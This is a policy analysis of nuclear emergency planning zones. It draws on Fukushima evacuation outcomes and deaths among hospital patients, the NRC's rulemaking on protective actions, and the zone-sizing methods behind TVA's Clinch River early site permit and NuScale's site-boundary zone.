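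## Fukushima as a test of offsite planning

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, after Thompson's 1997 paper and before the NRC decided to write a rule for small reactors. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup supplies. The accident is poor evidence about how a small modular reactor would behave, because these were large reactors of an old design, but it is better evidence about what a planned zone does for the people inside it and what happens to those just outside.

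### A release chosen to fit the zone

Japan had planning zones of 10 kilometres, about six miles, around Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour Fukushima Daini. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described how Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission justified this distance in its 2015 account of the response, which drew on the Japanese inquiries. The commission started with the doses at which people should shelter, 10 millisieverts to the whole body and 100 to a child's thyroid, and worked backwards to the release that would produce those doses at 8 and 10 kilometres. It did not consider the releases that engineers expected from severe reactor accidents. This method can never show that a zone is too small, because the release is chosen to fit the zone. The American task force of 1978 had instead started from core melts and asked how far their effects reached.

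Hospitals also planned for a small accident, like the one in 1999 at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, which had little effect offsite. Only one hospital had a manual for evacuating in a nuclear emergency.

Officials had planned to choose protective actions using one program to estimate the release from plant data and another, SPEEDI, to project the doses. The plant had lost power and could not supply the data, so officials based their decisions on the condition of the reactors, as American plans already provided. Better data might not have helped much, since none of the releases left by a monitored route.

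### The orders and how people followed them

The plant reported a nuclear emergency at 16:45 on 11 March, two hours after the earthquake. The first evacuation order came four hours later.

| Date and time | Issued by | Order or advice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Fukushima Prefecture | Evacuate within 2 km |
| 11 March, 21:23 | National government | Evacuate within 3 km, shelter from 3 to 10 km |
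| 12 March, 05:44 | National government | Evacuate within 10 km |
| 12 March, 18:25 | National government | Evacuate within 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 | National government | Shelter from 20 to 30 km |
| 25 March | National government | Consider leaving the 20 to 30 km area voluntarily |
| 22 April | National government | Leave contaminated areas beyond 20 km within about a month |

The prefecture and the national government issued the first two evacuation orders 33 minutes apart, and neither knew about the other's order. About 51,000 people lived within the 10-kilometre emergency planning zone, and about 78,000 lived within 20 kilometres of the plant.

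People who could travel by themselves left quickly. In Futaba, Okuma and Tomioka, which had many neighbourhoods inside the planned zone, 80 to 90 percent of residents left within a few hours of the order, despite damaged roads and traffic jams. The national order reached only three of the ten municipalities that had to evacuate. Officials in the other seven acted on news reports or their own judgement.

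Beyond 10 kilometres the response was slower and more confused. The local emergency headquarters had maps only for the planned zones, so towns got no detailed instructions about who had to leave, and clearing the 20-kilometre circle took about three days. Tomioka sent its residents to the village of Kawauchi, which had to evacuate four days later. More than a fifth of the evacuees from six nearby towns had to move more than six times.

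The 1980 American handbook described a ten-mile plan as a base for expanding the response. Japan's plan, which covered a shorter distance, worked as a base only in part. Most people beyond the planned area got out, but nobody had decided where they should go. The IAEA concluded that planners should size zones with severe accidents in mind and also prepare to act beyond those zones.

The largest release over land came on 15 March, when the wind changed direction and rain washed radioactive material to the ground. That evening monitoring teams measured 255 to 330 microsieverts an hour at three places more than 20 kilometres from the plant. Two days later they measured 170 at a point 30 kilometres (19 miles) north-west of the plant, a distance nearly twice the radius of an American zone. At that dose rate a person who stayed outdoors would have received about 4 millisieverts a day and reached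 the bottom of the American Protective Action Guide range in under three days.

The government advised people in that area to stay indoors on 29 March and ordered them to relocate on 22 April, more than five weeks after the first high readings. Before the accident nobody had set a dose at which people should relocate, and officials spent part of those weeks agreeing on a limit of 20 millisieverts a year. They also feared that extending the zone would cause confusion and anxiety. A larger zone would have helped these residents, and so would a dose limit agreed in advance.

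### Fifty miles for Americans

The United States at first supported Japan's distances. In an early statement, the NRC encouraged American citizens to follow Japanese instructions and described the ten-mile American standard as roughly equivalent to 20 kilometres. But on 16 March the NRC (2011) advised Americans within 50 miles of the reactors to leave, because doses there could exceed the lower Protective Action Guides.

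Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, explained the advice in a June letter to Senator Jim Webb. According to the NRC (2011), staff had run two computer projections with very little information about the plant. One assumed that the containment of a single reactor failed completely and leaked unfiltered for ten hours, giving a maximum dose of 95 rem at ten miles, 63 rem at twenty and 8 rem at fifty. The other assumed damage to two reactors and the complete failure of a spent fuel pool. Later information about that pool was more reassuring. Jaczko argued that events had still supported the advice, since Japan had raised its estimate of the release and extended its own protective actions. He also wrote that the NRC would do the same in the United States, where zones can expand "as conditions require".

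When the NRC faced a real core melt of unknown severity at Fukushima, it recommended evacuation to 50 miles, five times its own planning distance. This is consistent with the 1978 task force, which called for detailed planning within ten miles and expected officials to improvise beyond that. The area left to improvisation could be much larger than the planned area, since a 50-mile circle has 25 times the area of a ten-mile one.

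### Deaths among patients and the elderly

*Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 150,000 people had to evacuate. Over 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon after, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. Official sources attributed 51 deaths by April 2011 to the evacuation of hospitals and care homes within 20 kilometres of the plant. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, report that 43 patients died immediately after leaving three hospitals and another 17 within three months. These counts overlap, so adding them together would count some deaths twice.

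The worst case was Futaba Hospital, which was within five kilometres of the plant and so inside the planned zone. On 14 March some of its patients spent over ten hours travelling about 230 kilometres to a high school with no medical facilities. Three died on the way and eleven more by early the next morning. Rescuers left other patients behind, and four of them died at the hospital.

*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers five care homes in Minamisoma that were outside the compulsory evacuation zone but evacuated out of fear of radiation or because food, fuel and medicine were running out. Of the 328 people living there on the day of the earthquake, 75 died within a year. Their death rate was 2.7 times the rate before the disaster. At the earlier rate about 28 would have died, which implies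 about 47 extra deaths.

Some of those people would have died even if they had stayed, because the earthquake itself disrupted care. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) compared three of the homes with two in the neighbouring city of Soma that did not evacuate. In the first 90 days, the death rate among residents was about eight times its earlier level in the evacuated homes and about two and a half times its earlier level in the Soma homes.

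Murakami and colleagues then compared the evacuation with radiation exposure by the days of life expectancy lost to each. The 191 residents lost about 11,000 days to the hurried evacuation, or 58 days each. If residents and staff had stayed until 20 June and then moved to places that were ready for them, they would have lost a combined 27 days to radiation, from doses of about 1 millisievert. Even if everyone had received 100 millisieverts, they would have lost 5,800 days, about half the loss from the evacuation.

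These figures rely on knowing where the plume went, which nobody knew at the time. The homes were roughly 12 to 19 miles from the plant, and the NRC's projection of a total containment failure gave a maximum dose of 63 rem, or 630 millisieverts, at 20 miles. If the loss of life rises at least in proportion to dose, the residents and staff would have lost more than 36,000 days of life from that dose. By this rough calculation, even such a badly run evacuation would have been worthwhile if the chance of that dose at the homes had been above about 30 percent. By 19 March, when most of the homes began evacuating, the largest release was over, so the case for a slower evacuation was stronger than it had been a week earlier.

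The doses the wider public avoided are harder to estimate. The IAEA quotes the United Nations committee on radiation effects, which expected no discernible increase in radiation-related illness. But many of the people most at risk had already left, so the forecast does not show what would have happened if they had stayed.

### Which deaths planning might have prevented

Better planning for Futaba Hospital's actual patients would probably have prevented most of the deaths there. The prefecture did not know that many of the patients were bedridden. No hospital in the prefecture could take them, and the shelters would not accept anyone not yet checked for contamination. Rescue teams could not contact one another, and one left without searching every building.

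A later evacuation went much better. From 17 March, disaster medical teams moved more than 400 patients out of hospitals and care homes between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant. They triaged the patients, transported them in ambulances and military vehicles, and gave medical care on the way. The evacuation took four days and nobody died. This supports the case for all-hazards planning, because these teams exist for any disaster and worked in an area with no radiological plan. But they needed two days to get permission, largely because they and the radiation medical system answered to different ministries. A radiological plan could have settled that beforehand.

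The evidence from care homes is less clear-cut. Nomura and colleagues found that one home's death rate did not rise. It had heating, food, its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government help, and its residents moved only once. Three homes that left without government help arrived at places with only floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. But preparation cannot make a move safe for everyone. Another home had good vehicles and government help, yet its death rate nearly quadrupled, perhaps because its residents were sicker.

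Evacuation distance seems to have mattered less than the care given before departure and after arrival. Nomura and colleagues found no clear effect of distance, and *Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals* reports lower mortality among patients who were moved further.

Sheltering indoors also needs preparation. Matsumoto and colleagues note that damaged buildings and shortages of staff and supplies can make it impossible whatever the radiation level. They also report estimates by Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency for people who spend two days indoors after a release and then five days without protection. These people would receive about 40 percent of the dose they would get without any protection if the release were large, and about 60 percent if operators vented the containment in a controlled way. Doses within 30 kilometres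 could still exceed 100 millisieverts in a large release.

Evacuation planning can do less to prevent deaths that come later. More than 30 percent of the deaths that Minamisoma officials certified as disaster-related occurred over six months after the earthquake. Certification is a legal decision made when families apply, so it may miss some deaths.

### The petition to weigh harm against benefit

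People who favour smaller zones can cite these deaths. American plans link evacuation to plant conditions, so people near a plant may have to leave before anyone knows whether a release will reach them. With a smaller zone, fewer frail people would have to leave on that basis, which might save lives if the radiation dose would be low.

The Minamisoma care homes are evidence against this argument. They were outside both the planned zone and the compulsory evacuation area but evacuated anyway, with less help than a plan might have given them. Leaving a care home out of a zone does not ensure that its residents will stay or that staying will be safe.

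In 2014, after considering Fukushima, the NRC refused a petition to widen the zones and concluded that their basis was still valid for existing reactors. In June 2020, Thomas McKenna filed a petition that raised the opposite concern, that protective actions could kill more people than they saved. He did not ask for smaller zones, but he asked the NRC to study the health risks of displacement, help officials weigh them against the risks of radiation, and require that protective actions be likely to do more good than harm.

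In *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency*, published on 21 July 2025, the NRC agreed to consider all of this in its rulemaking, including amendments requiring that protective actions do more good than harm. The EPA's manual on the Protective Action Guides already includes that principle, but the NRC's regulations do not. The NRC did not commit to any particular rule.

McKenna estimated that displacement after a general emergency might cause 12 times as many deaths as radiation, and 15 times as many among elderly people in care homes. For people who relocate because projected doses exceed the Protective Action Guides, he estimated 24 to 600 deaths from displacement for every radiation death prevented. This ratio is more useful because it counts the deaths that relocation prevents, but its very wide range suggests that it depends heavily on the assumptions.

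The NRC partly accepted this argument. Its 2021 study of displacement had found excess deaths among vulnerable groups and other physical harm in the general population, and it supported the claim that long displacement may kill more people than radiation. But the agency denied that its guidance would cause excessive evacuations. Its earlier studies had found that evacuations save lives, "whether pre-planned or ad hoc", although those studies had not examined the health effects of long displacement.

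This reply attributes most of the harm to long displacement, but the first move may be worse for frail people. Nomura and colleagues found that the risk of death was about twice as high after the first move as after later ones, though they note that people who survived the first move may have been more resilient. A rule that dealt only with how soon people can go home would not address the risk of the first move.

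The Nuclear Energy Institute generally supported the petition, while opponents included Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group. Opponents argued that the petition would weaken defence in depth and expose women, children and fetuses to more radiation. The NRC answered that emergency planning would remain an independent layer of protection, and that officials should weigh the danger of moving people as well as the risk of cancer. One opponent argued that a serious meltdown had happened every seven years on average. The NRC rejected that average as a forecast, and added that under its planning basis emergency plans are effective "regardless of the accident probability".

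### What SOARCA found

McKenna relied on the NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, or SOARCA, for his claim that modern estimates of radiation harm are much smaller than older ones. The main report, published in 2012, covers simulated severe accidents at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. A later study covers Sequoyah in Tennessee. In the Peach Bottom and Surry analyses, every accident developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated, even when operators failed to stop it. The NRC reports that the accidents would cause essentially no early deaths and a very small increase in the risk of fatal cancer.

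SOARCA's models include evacuation and other protective actions, so its finding of almost no early deaths does not show what would happen if nobody left. The NRC tested how the timing of protective actions affected risk, and it modelled schools and hospitals separately from the general public. But it did not use SOARCA to compare evacuation with sheltering, and the results do not include deaths from displacement. SOARCA also left out accidents in spent fuel pools, which were part of the NRC's reason for its 50-mile advice in 2011.

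The slower accidents may lead the NRC to change its rules on how quickly plants must act in an emergency. The 15-minute limit for notifying state and local officials is based on the Reactor Safety Study's finding that a release could begin within half an hour. In the 2025 decision, the NRC said that SOARCA and newer reactor designs probably no longer support that assumption, and that it would consider the timing of protective action recommendations. In 1997, Thompson judged that an extra hour of warning was too little to justify relaxing the notification rules.

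More time helps officials weigh the options, but only if they have somewhere to send people. The Fukushima accident developed slowly. Unit 1 exploded about a day after the earthquake, and the largest release over land came on the fourth day. The Futaba patients left on the third day, before that release, but there was still no hospital ready to take them.

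## The Clinch River site permit

When the NRC decided in 2015 to write an emergency planning rule for small reactors, its commissioners told the staff to consider exemptions from the existing rules for any applications that arrived before the new rule was finished. On 12 May 2016 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, applied for an early site permit for two or more small reactors beside the Clinch River in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An early site permit settles questions about a site, including some about emergency planning, before the applicant asks to build there.

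Few people live close to the site. TVA estimated 856 residents within two miles, plus up to 197 visitors at a recreational vehicle park. About 186,500 people live within fifteen miles. The site borders the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation, where the government has handled radioactive material since the 1940s.

### Two plans and no reactor

TVA had not chosen a reactor. According to the NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, the part of the staff's safety evaluation that covers emergency planning, TVA drew on four unfinished designs from BWX Technologies, Holtec, NuScale and Westinghouse. It combined the most demanding value of each parameter into a hypothetical "surrogate plant". The permit would cover any reactor that stayed within those values.

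One reactor could produce up to 800 megawatts of heat, and the whole site up to 2,420, almost as much as the reactor at Surry. Both figures were far above the 1980 rule's 250-megawatt limit for case-by-case zones, so TVA needed exemptions.

The Tennessee Valley Authority submitted two emergency plans and proposed to pick one after choosing a reactor. The first had a zone of about two miles and needed two exemptions, both concerning the ten-mile distance. It kept everything else that a ten-mile zone requires, including offsite plans and evacuation time estimates. The second had a site-boundary zone and needed 25 exemptions, which removed the requirements for state and local radiological plans, a system to alert the public, evacuation time estimates and protective actions chosen in advance. The operator would still have an emergency plan for the plant, estimate any release and report it to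 local officials.

TVA argued that an accident at a small reactor would be about as dangerous to people nearby as one at an ordinary industrial or chemical plant, for which communities rely on all-hazards planning. It promised to work with the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency on a joint response plan within the state's general emergency plan. If the chosen reactor failed the dose tests at the site boundary but passed them at two miles, TVA would use the two-mile plan. If it failed both, TVA would have to write a new plan.

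### How the method sizes a zone

In TVA's method, the applicant selects accidents and sorts them into three groups, estimates the source term for each, calculates the doses at each distance, and compares the doses with a limit. The groups come from the 1978 task force, but the method adds numerical frequency thresholds.

| Group | Accidents that count | Limit beyond the edge of the zone |
|---|---|---|
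| Design-basis accidents | Those in the plant's licence application | Less than 1 rem over four days |
| Less severe core melts | Melts with an intact containment, and accidents more frequent than 1 in a million a year | Less than 1 rem over four days |
| More severe core melts | Melts with a failed or bypassed containment, if more frequent than 1 in 10 million a year | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 200 rem, given core damage |

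The applicant starts with every accident sequence more frequent than once in 100 million years and groups those that have similar timing and leave similar equipment working. The grouping makes it harder to get an accident below a frequency threshold by splitting it into several rarer ones.

The 1 rem limit is the bottom of the Protective Action Guide range. The calculation uses average weather at the site, which makes TVA's test easier to pass than if it used the much worse weather that the 1978 task force assumed for design-basis accidents. The NRC staff describe the purpose of the ten-mile zone as reducing doses "under unfavorable atmospheric conditions".

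For the more severe melts, the applicant calculates a conditional probability at each distance r:

P(r) = Σ fᵢ pᵢ(r) / F

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i, pᵢ(r) is the chance that someone at distance r would receive more than 200 rem if that accident happened, and F is the total core damage frequency. The zone must reach at least as far as the distance at which P falls below 1 in 1,000. (The NRC's evaluation expresses this limit "per reactor-year", but dividing one yearly frequency by another leaves a plain probability.)

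Like the 1978 curves, P is conditional on core damage, so making every accident ten times rarer would not in itself change it. But prevention also affects which accidents the applicant adds up, because the method leaves out any expected fewer than ten times in 100 million years. Suppose a reactor's core would be damaged 100 times in that period. In one accident, expected 20 times, the containment fails and a person at the boundary has a 0.4 percent chance of receiving more than 200 rem. This accident adds 0.0008 to P, so the plant passes. Three other containment failures, each expected eight times and each with a 1 percent chance of such a dose, would raise P to 0.0032, more than three times the limit, but the method leaves them out.

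The cut-off could also exclude every core melt from the 200 rem test. TVA told the NRC that small reactors have a design goal of reducing core damage frequency by a factor of 1,000 or more. A 1,000-fold reduction from the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 5 in 100,000 a year would be 1 in 20 million a year. The combined frequency of all core melts at such a plant, with or without containment failure, would then be below the cut-off for a single one.

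Thompson had said in 1997 that the NRC would have to settle the cut-off before it could shrink the zone. At Clinch River, the staff put off that decision until someone applied to build a particular reactor. But they wrote that TVA's frequency thresholds "appear to be reasonable" and judged the method as a whole acceptable.

### The audit and the assumed release

The staff asked TVA to show that a real design could meet these limits. TVA sent a worked example for a 160-megawatt reactor, and the staff audited the calculation. The NRC's evaluation does not name the design, but NEI's *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won’t Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones* identifies it as NuScale's. NEI dates the audit report to July 2018, while the NRC's evaluation dates the staff's summary to 22 May 2018.

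The doses at the site boundary were far below 1 rem. NEI reported that a NuScale plant at Clinch River would meet the conditions for a site-boundary zone. The staff wrote, more cautiously, that an applicant who chose this design would probably be able to justify such a zone, but that the example did not necessarily support a zone of less than ten miles for any other design.

Their caution was justified because the audit tested the method on the kind of reactor that least needed the exemptions. The example design had no containment failures above the cut-off, so nobody applied the 200 rem test. At 160 megawatts, it was also small enough to qualify for a case-by-case zone under the 1980 rule.

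To cover larger reactors, TVA built a composite source term from the design-basis release for an 800-megawatt design and the releases from a design-basis accident and a severe accident at the 160-megawatt design. For each radioactive isotope and each period, TVA took the largest of the three releases, then added these maximums over four days and increased the total by 25 percent. Further adjustments for the dose program raised the margin slightly. The resulting doses stayed within TVA's limits at the site boundary.

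The composite release, which the permit lists isotope by isotope, totals about 200,000 curies. Some 97 percent of it is krypton and xenon, gases that do not settle on the ground. Collins and colleagues estimate that the worst core melts release hundreds of millions of curies. The composite includes 679 curies of iodine-131. An 800-megawatt core holds roughly 20 million, so the assumed release is about one part in 30,000 of the core's iodine-131. None of the three accidents seems to involve a containment failure, so the composite represents the release from a plant whose containment works.

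The result depends heavily on assumptions. The vendor of the 800-megawatt design had calculated a dose of 4.35 rem at the edge of its exclusion area for the design-basis accident used in the composite. TVA could add to that release and still get less than 1 rem because it used the distances at Clinch River and average weather instead of the vendor's distances and weather. The commissioners noted that a scaled-down version of Westinghouse's large AP1000 reactor would release about 25 percent more than the surrogate plant, and that the staff had calculated an even higher figure. TVA's margin in the composite roughly cancels that difference, leaving little room for error.

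Condition 5 of the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Early Site Permit* requires a later applicant to show that the releases used to size its zone fall within the listed composite amounts. To use the site-boundary exemptions, the applicant must also meet every limit in TVA's method at the site boundary. A reactor with larger releases could still get a licence, but TVA would have to ask for a variance or plan for a ten-mile zone.

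Condition 5 is stricter than the 200 rem test, because a release that gives less than 1 rem at the boundary in average weather is very unlikely to give anyone there 200 rem. A large release from a failed containment would exceed the listed amounts, so a reactor could use the exemptions only if all such accidents were estimated to happen less than once in 10 million years. Whether Clinch River can have a site-boundary zone therefore depends mainly on those estimates.

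The commissioners asked whether they could drop the condition and leave the staff to check the zone later. In answers after the hearing, the NRC (2019) staff said no, because the exemptions would then have too little basis. TVA had studied obstacles to emergency planning only out to two miles, so the NRC needed some factual reason to believe that the remaining eight miles did not matter.

### FEMA's objection

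FEMA judges whether offsite emergency plans around nuclear plants are adequate. In February 2017 the NRC asked it to review the two-mile plan, and FEMA and the Tennessee agency found no physical obstacle to evacuating that area. The NRC did not formally consult FEMA about the site-boundary plan, although the two agencies discussed it in meetings.

In a letter to the NRC a month before the hearing, FEMA (2019) refused to endorse either zone for any small reactor unless the accident analysis covered "the full spectrum of threats", including insiders, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and national security emergencies. FEMA sent a second letter in August, after the hearing. Together, the letters made a broad case against limiting emergency planning to the area within the site boundary.

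FEMA's main argument was that offsite response depends on work done beforehand. It wrote that radiological planning is "unique" and that the general all-hazards framework does not cover it sufficiently. In a worst case, local organisations without a radiological plan might struggle to protect the public. In its second letter, FEMA rejected the idea that officials could scale up a response from "non-existent plans", without the necessary equipment and with too few trained people. It said any such response would probably be less well coordinated. FEMA thought the best way to ensure readiness was to develop, practise and assess local capabilities, as communities around large plants already do.

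FEMA also argued that the NRC was misusing the Protective Action Guides, because the guides are only triggers for action in an emergency and cannot show whether a community needs a plan. It quoted the 1978 task force's remark that planning was a matter of prudence rather than necessity, and concluded that the size of a zone should not depend on technical criteria alone.

FEMA wanted state, local and tribal governments to have a central role in deciding what planning a reactor needed. It doubted that they could count on a large and immediate federal response, because federal agencies might be dealing with several disasters or a national emergency at the same time. It also said it knew of no commercial power reactor whose emergency planning zone ended at the site boundary. The five-mile zones that the NRC cited as precedents had extended into the surrounding communities.

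FEMA wrote its July letter while the NRC was preparing the general rule for small reactors, and promised to comment on that rule separately. FEMA's objections already applied to the rule, because it had withheld its endorsement from "any" small reactor with such a zone.

### The NRC's reply

The staff made two separate arguments in their answers to the commissioners, in NRC (2019), and their response to FEMA's second letter in September 2019. The first is that an offsite radiological plan is unnecessary if the dose at the boundary is too low to call for protective action. The second is that, if this turned out to be wrong, local officials could respond under their all-hazards plans.

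The staff based their decision on the first argument. They said they had not relied on any assumption about how well all-hazards planning works, and they conceded that response capabilities would not be the same without formal offsite planning. When they wrote that a smaller zone would give "the same level of protection", they meant it would meet the same dose criteria. A less dangerous plant needs less capability to respond, just as a small chemical store needs less emergency planning than a refinery.

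This is a reasonable principle, and it answers FEMA's complaint about the guides if the dose estimates are right. The task force used the guides to decide how far to plan. The EPA's 1992 manual also says zones are unnecessary if doses above the guides "cannot" occur offsite. The 2013 manual contained a similar sentence, which the 2017 edition dropped, but the staff decided the omission did not matter because the technical reasoning behind the sentence remained. However, TVA's method shows only that such doses do not occur in average weather in accidents frequent enough to pass the cut-offs.

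The claim that the method protects people as well as the existing rule also went untested. The commissioners asked what size zones the method would give for four large reactors: Ginna, Three Mile Island 1, Indian Point 2 and Diablo Canyon 1. The staff replied that they lacked the information and that the work would take substantial time. The comparison would have been a good check. If the method gave about ten miles for those plants, a smaller zone at Clinch River would reflect the safety of small reactors. If it gave much less, the method would be more lenient than the basis for the existing zone.

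The staff argued that sabotage changes how an accident starts but not how fast the fuel melts or how much radioactive material escapes. Studies after the attacks of September 2001 had found that releases from hostile acts would be no worse than those already in the planning basis. This argument works well for the ten-mile zone, whose basis includes the largest releases in the Reactor Safety Study, but less well for TVA's method, which leaves out large releases if they are rare enough. An accident may be rare because it requires several unrelated failures at once, and an attacker could cause them all deliberately. FEMA's remedy is also flawed, because nobody can estimate the yearly frequency of sabotage with much confidence. The NRC could instead ask applicants to report the doses from the accidents they leave out, however rare.

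### Would all-hazards planning be enough?

The argument about all-hazards planning matters only if a release exceeds the estimates. At the hearing, Commissioner Jeff Baran asked whether all-hazards planning would be "just as effective in an actual radiological emergency" as a dedicated plan. The staff cited FEMA's general planning guide, which they read as treating radiation as one hazard among many. FEMA replied that the staff had misrepresented it. Under the guide, communities should add a section on radiological incidents that covers their particular concerns, training and resources, so a community that followed it would already have a plan for such incidents.

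In their later response, the NRC staff offered some evidence that emergencies have a lot in common. An evacuation takes much the same work whether the cause is a flood, a wildfire or a chemical spill. When staff run an information centre during a hurricane, FEMA can count that towards their next nuclear exercise. The NRC staff added that emergency workers often improvise and save people from immediate danger, so they should also be able to protect people from a possible cancer years later.

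The last point assumes a small release. At a plant that qualified for a site-boundary zone, officials would need to protect the public mainly if the release was larger than the analysis allowed for or came from an accident the analysis left out. After a containment failure, some people near the plant could receive doses high enough to make them ill within days. The staff cannot use the low estimated doses to show that improvisation would be good enough in an accident where those estimates were wrong.

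Fukushima offers some support to both agencies. The disaster medical teams moved patients safely without a radiological plan, but such a plan could have prevented the kinds of delays that occurred over permission, contamination checks and relocation. General planning can provide vehicles, shelters and a chain of command, but is less likely to provide radiation monitors, contamination screening or dose limits agreed in advance.

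Clinch River is unusually easy to manage without a dedicated emergency plan. Local emergency services already support the Oak Ridge Reservation, and TVA has an agreement with a federal centre in Oak Ridge that trains people to treat radiation injuries. TVA would invite state and local bodies to its drills, but they would not have to attend. Other sites would start with much less support, so success at Oak Ridge would be weak evidence that all-hazards planning is enough elsewhere.

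Extending the two-mile plan would have cost less than these arguments might suggest. The plan would cover 856 residents and one campground, and local officials could practise and expand it. The argument against requiring it is that the NRC would have to require the same for every small reactor, including some with many more neighbours, for a benefit that the staff consider very small. NEI warned that applying the existing rules to new designs would make them less competitive.

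### The hearing and the permit

Three groups petitioned to intervene on 12 June 2017. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and the Tennessee Environmental Council filed a joint request with expert declarations (SACE, 2017), and the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (2017) filed its own. On 14 August 2019 the commissioners held a mandatory hearing, which the NRC holds before issuing a site permit even if nobody contests it. The detailed challenges to the smaller zones came in the commissioners' questions and FEMA's letters.

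In a joint paper published before the decision, ClearPath (2019), Third Way and the US Nuclear Industry Council urged the NRC to approve TVA's method for Clinch River and for advanced reactors not cooled by water. They called it an important precedent.

On 17 December 2019 the NRC (2019) announced that the commissioners had found the staff's review adequate and authorised the permit, which is valid for up to 20 years. The same day, the agency proposed its general emergency planning rule for small reactors. Utility Dive reported that TVA had no plans to build a reactor at the time.

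The commissioners approved the exemptions and the method but did not approve a zone. The staff had told them that any later applicant would have to run the calculation for a real reactor, and that the NRC would then examine the frequency cut-offs and accidents affecting several reactors at once. Such accidents matter at a site that could hold several reactors, as Fukushima showed.

### The project in 2026

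TVA has since chosen the BWRX-300, a boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi that produces about 300 megawatts of electricity. This reactor was not among the four designs the site permit was based on. In July 2025 the NRC published a notice of TVA's application for a construction permit for the first unit, and in 2026 it published the final supplement to the site's environmental impact statement. The NRC also allowed TVA to begin excavating before it had a construction permit.

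The BWRX-300 produces about 870 megawatts of heat, more than the 800 that the early site permit allows for one reactor. TVA therefore needs a variance to build it under that permit. To use the exemptions, TVA also has to show that the reactor's releases fit within a composite made from two other designs, or justify a variance from that composite.

The 2023 rule gives TVA another way to get a smaller zone. It covers water-cooled reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, including the BWRX-300, and an applicant that follows it does not need the Clinch River exemptions. Either way, TVA does not have to submit its final emergency plan until it applies for an operating licence. The early site permit includes two possible zones, one ending at the site boundary and one extending two miles, but the BWRX-300 does not automatically qualify for either.

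## NuScale's method for a site-boundary zone

NuScale Power, an Oregon company founded in 2007, designed the 160-megawatt reactor in the Clinch River audit. TVA had asked for exemptions at one site, but NuScale wanted the NRC to approve a general method that any buyer of its reactors could use to calculate a zone without first having to argue about how to do it. The company submitted the method, which it numbered TR-0915-17772, in December 2015 as *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones*. It later revised the report under the same title. The most informative versions are Revision 1 (2018) and Revision 3 (2022), the one that the NRC staff approved.

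NuScale believes a site-boundary zone would let customers for a plant's heat locate closer to the plant and would greatly reduce the owner's planning costs, World Nuclear News reported in *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning*.

NuScale treats parts of the method as trade secrets, arguing that competitors could otherwise use it without paying. In the public copy of the 2015 version, even the headings of the sections on choosing accidents and calculating doses are blank. The later versions show most of the structure but still omit some of the thresholds.

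### A small reactor in a pool

A NuScale module holds its reactor core, steam generators and pressuriser in one vessel inside a close-fitting containment vessel. Up to 12 modules stand partly submerged in a shared pool below ground level. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, and the heat eventually passes into the pool. After a design-basis accident, the safety systems should work for at least 72 hours without electricity or operator action.

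Each of the original modules produces about 5 percent of the heat of a large plant. This is the strongest part of NuScale's case by the reasoning of the 1978 task force, because a smaller core reduces the dose from an accident regardless of how likely the accident is. If the same fraction of the core escapes and dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, one module gives the same dose at about 1.4 miles that a large plant gives at ten miles. Twelve modules releasing together would give that dose at about seven miles. Size alone might therefore justify a zone of a mile or two, provided the modules do not fail together. To shrink the zone to the site boundary, NuScale also needs containments that hold, or accidents rare enough to leave out of the analysis.

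In its application for design certification, NuScale estimated that equipment failures at full power would damage a module's core about 3 times in 10 billion years. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the plants of the 1970s was more than 100,000 times higher.

The very low estimate of core damage frequency covers equipment failures but not earthquakes or dropped modules. To refuel a module, operators lift it with a crane and carry it across the pool, and the NRC staff considered a dropped module the most likely cause of core damage in the design. The sizing method does not depend on the equipment-failure estimate. The 2018 version required applicants to show only that a whole plant would suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years and a large release less than once in a million years.

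### From a list of accidents to a distance

The applicant begins with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of its own plant, which must cover equipment failures, fires, floods, storms and earthquakes in every operating mode, including refuelling. It discards the rarest core damage accidents and sorts the rest by whether the containment holds. It then simulates the release from each accident and calculates doses at increasing distances. It also includes a standard release into an intact containment, taken from the plant's safety analysis, so the calculation always contains at least one accident. The zone ends at the largest distance that any test requires and can never be smaller than the site.

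In accidents where the containment holds, the dose at the edge of the zone must not exceed 1 rem in average weather, or 5 rem when the weather disperses the plume less than it does 95 percent of the time. TVA's test used only average weather, so NuScale's is somewhat stricter, although in 2018 NuScale described the 5 rem limit as mainly a confirmation.

When the containment fails or the release bypasses it, the test uses an acute dose of 200 rem. In 2018, the chance of exceeding that dose had to be below 1 in 1,000. The public copy of the 2022 version omits the wording of this test, so outsiders cannot tell whether NuScale kept that limit.

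In the 2018 version, if every accident with an intact containment was too rare to pass the cut-off, the applicant still had to include the most frequent one. This requirement did not apply to accidents with a failed containment. If all of those were too rare, as in the Clinch River audit, the applicant could skip the 200 rem test.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside panel of safety experts, gives the cut-off in its letter about the method, *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022). The table compares the two versions.

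| Part of the method | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents other than earthquakes | Several frequency bands, withheld | Count if core damage is more frequent than 1 in 10 million a year |
| Earthquakes | Leave out if the plant can very probably survive 1.67 times its design earthquake | Threshold withheld |
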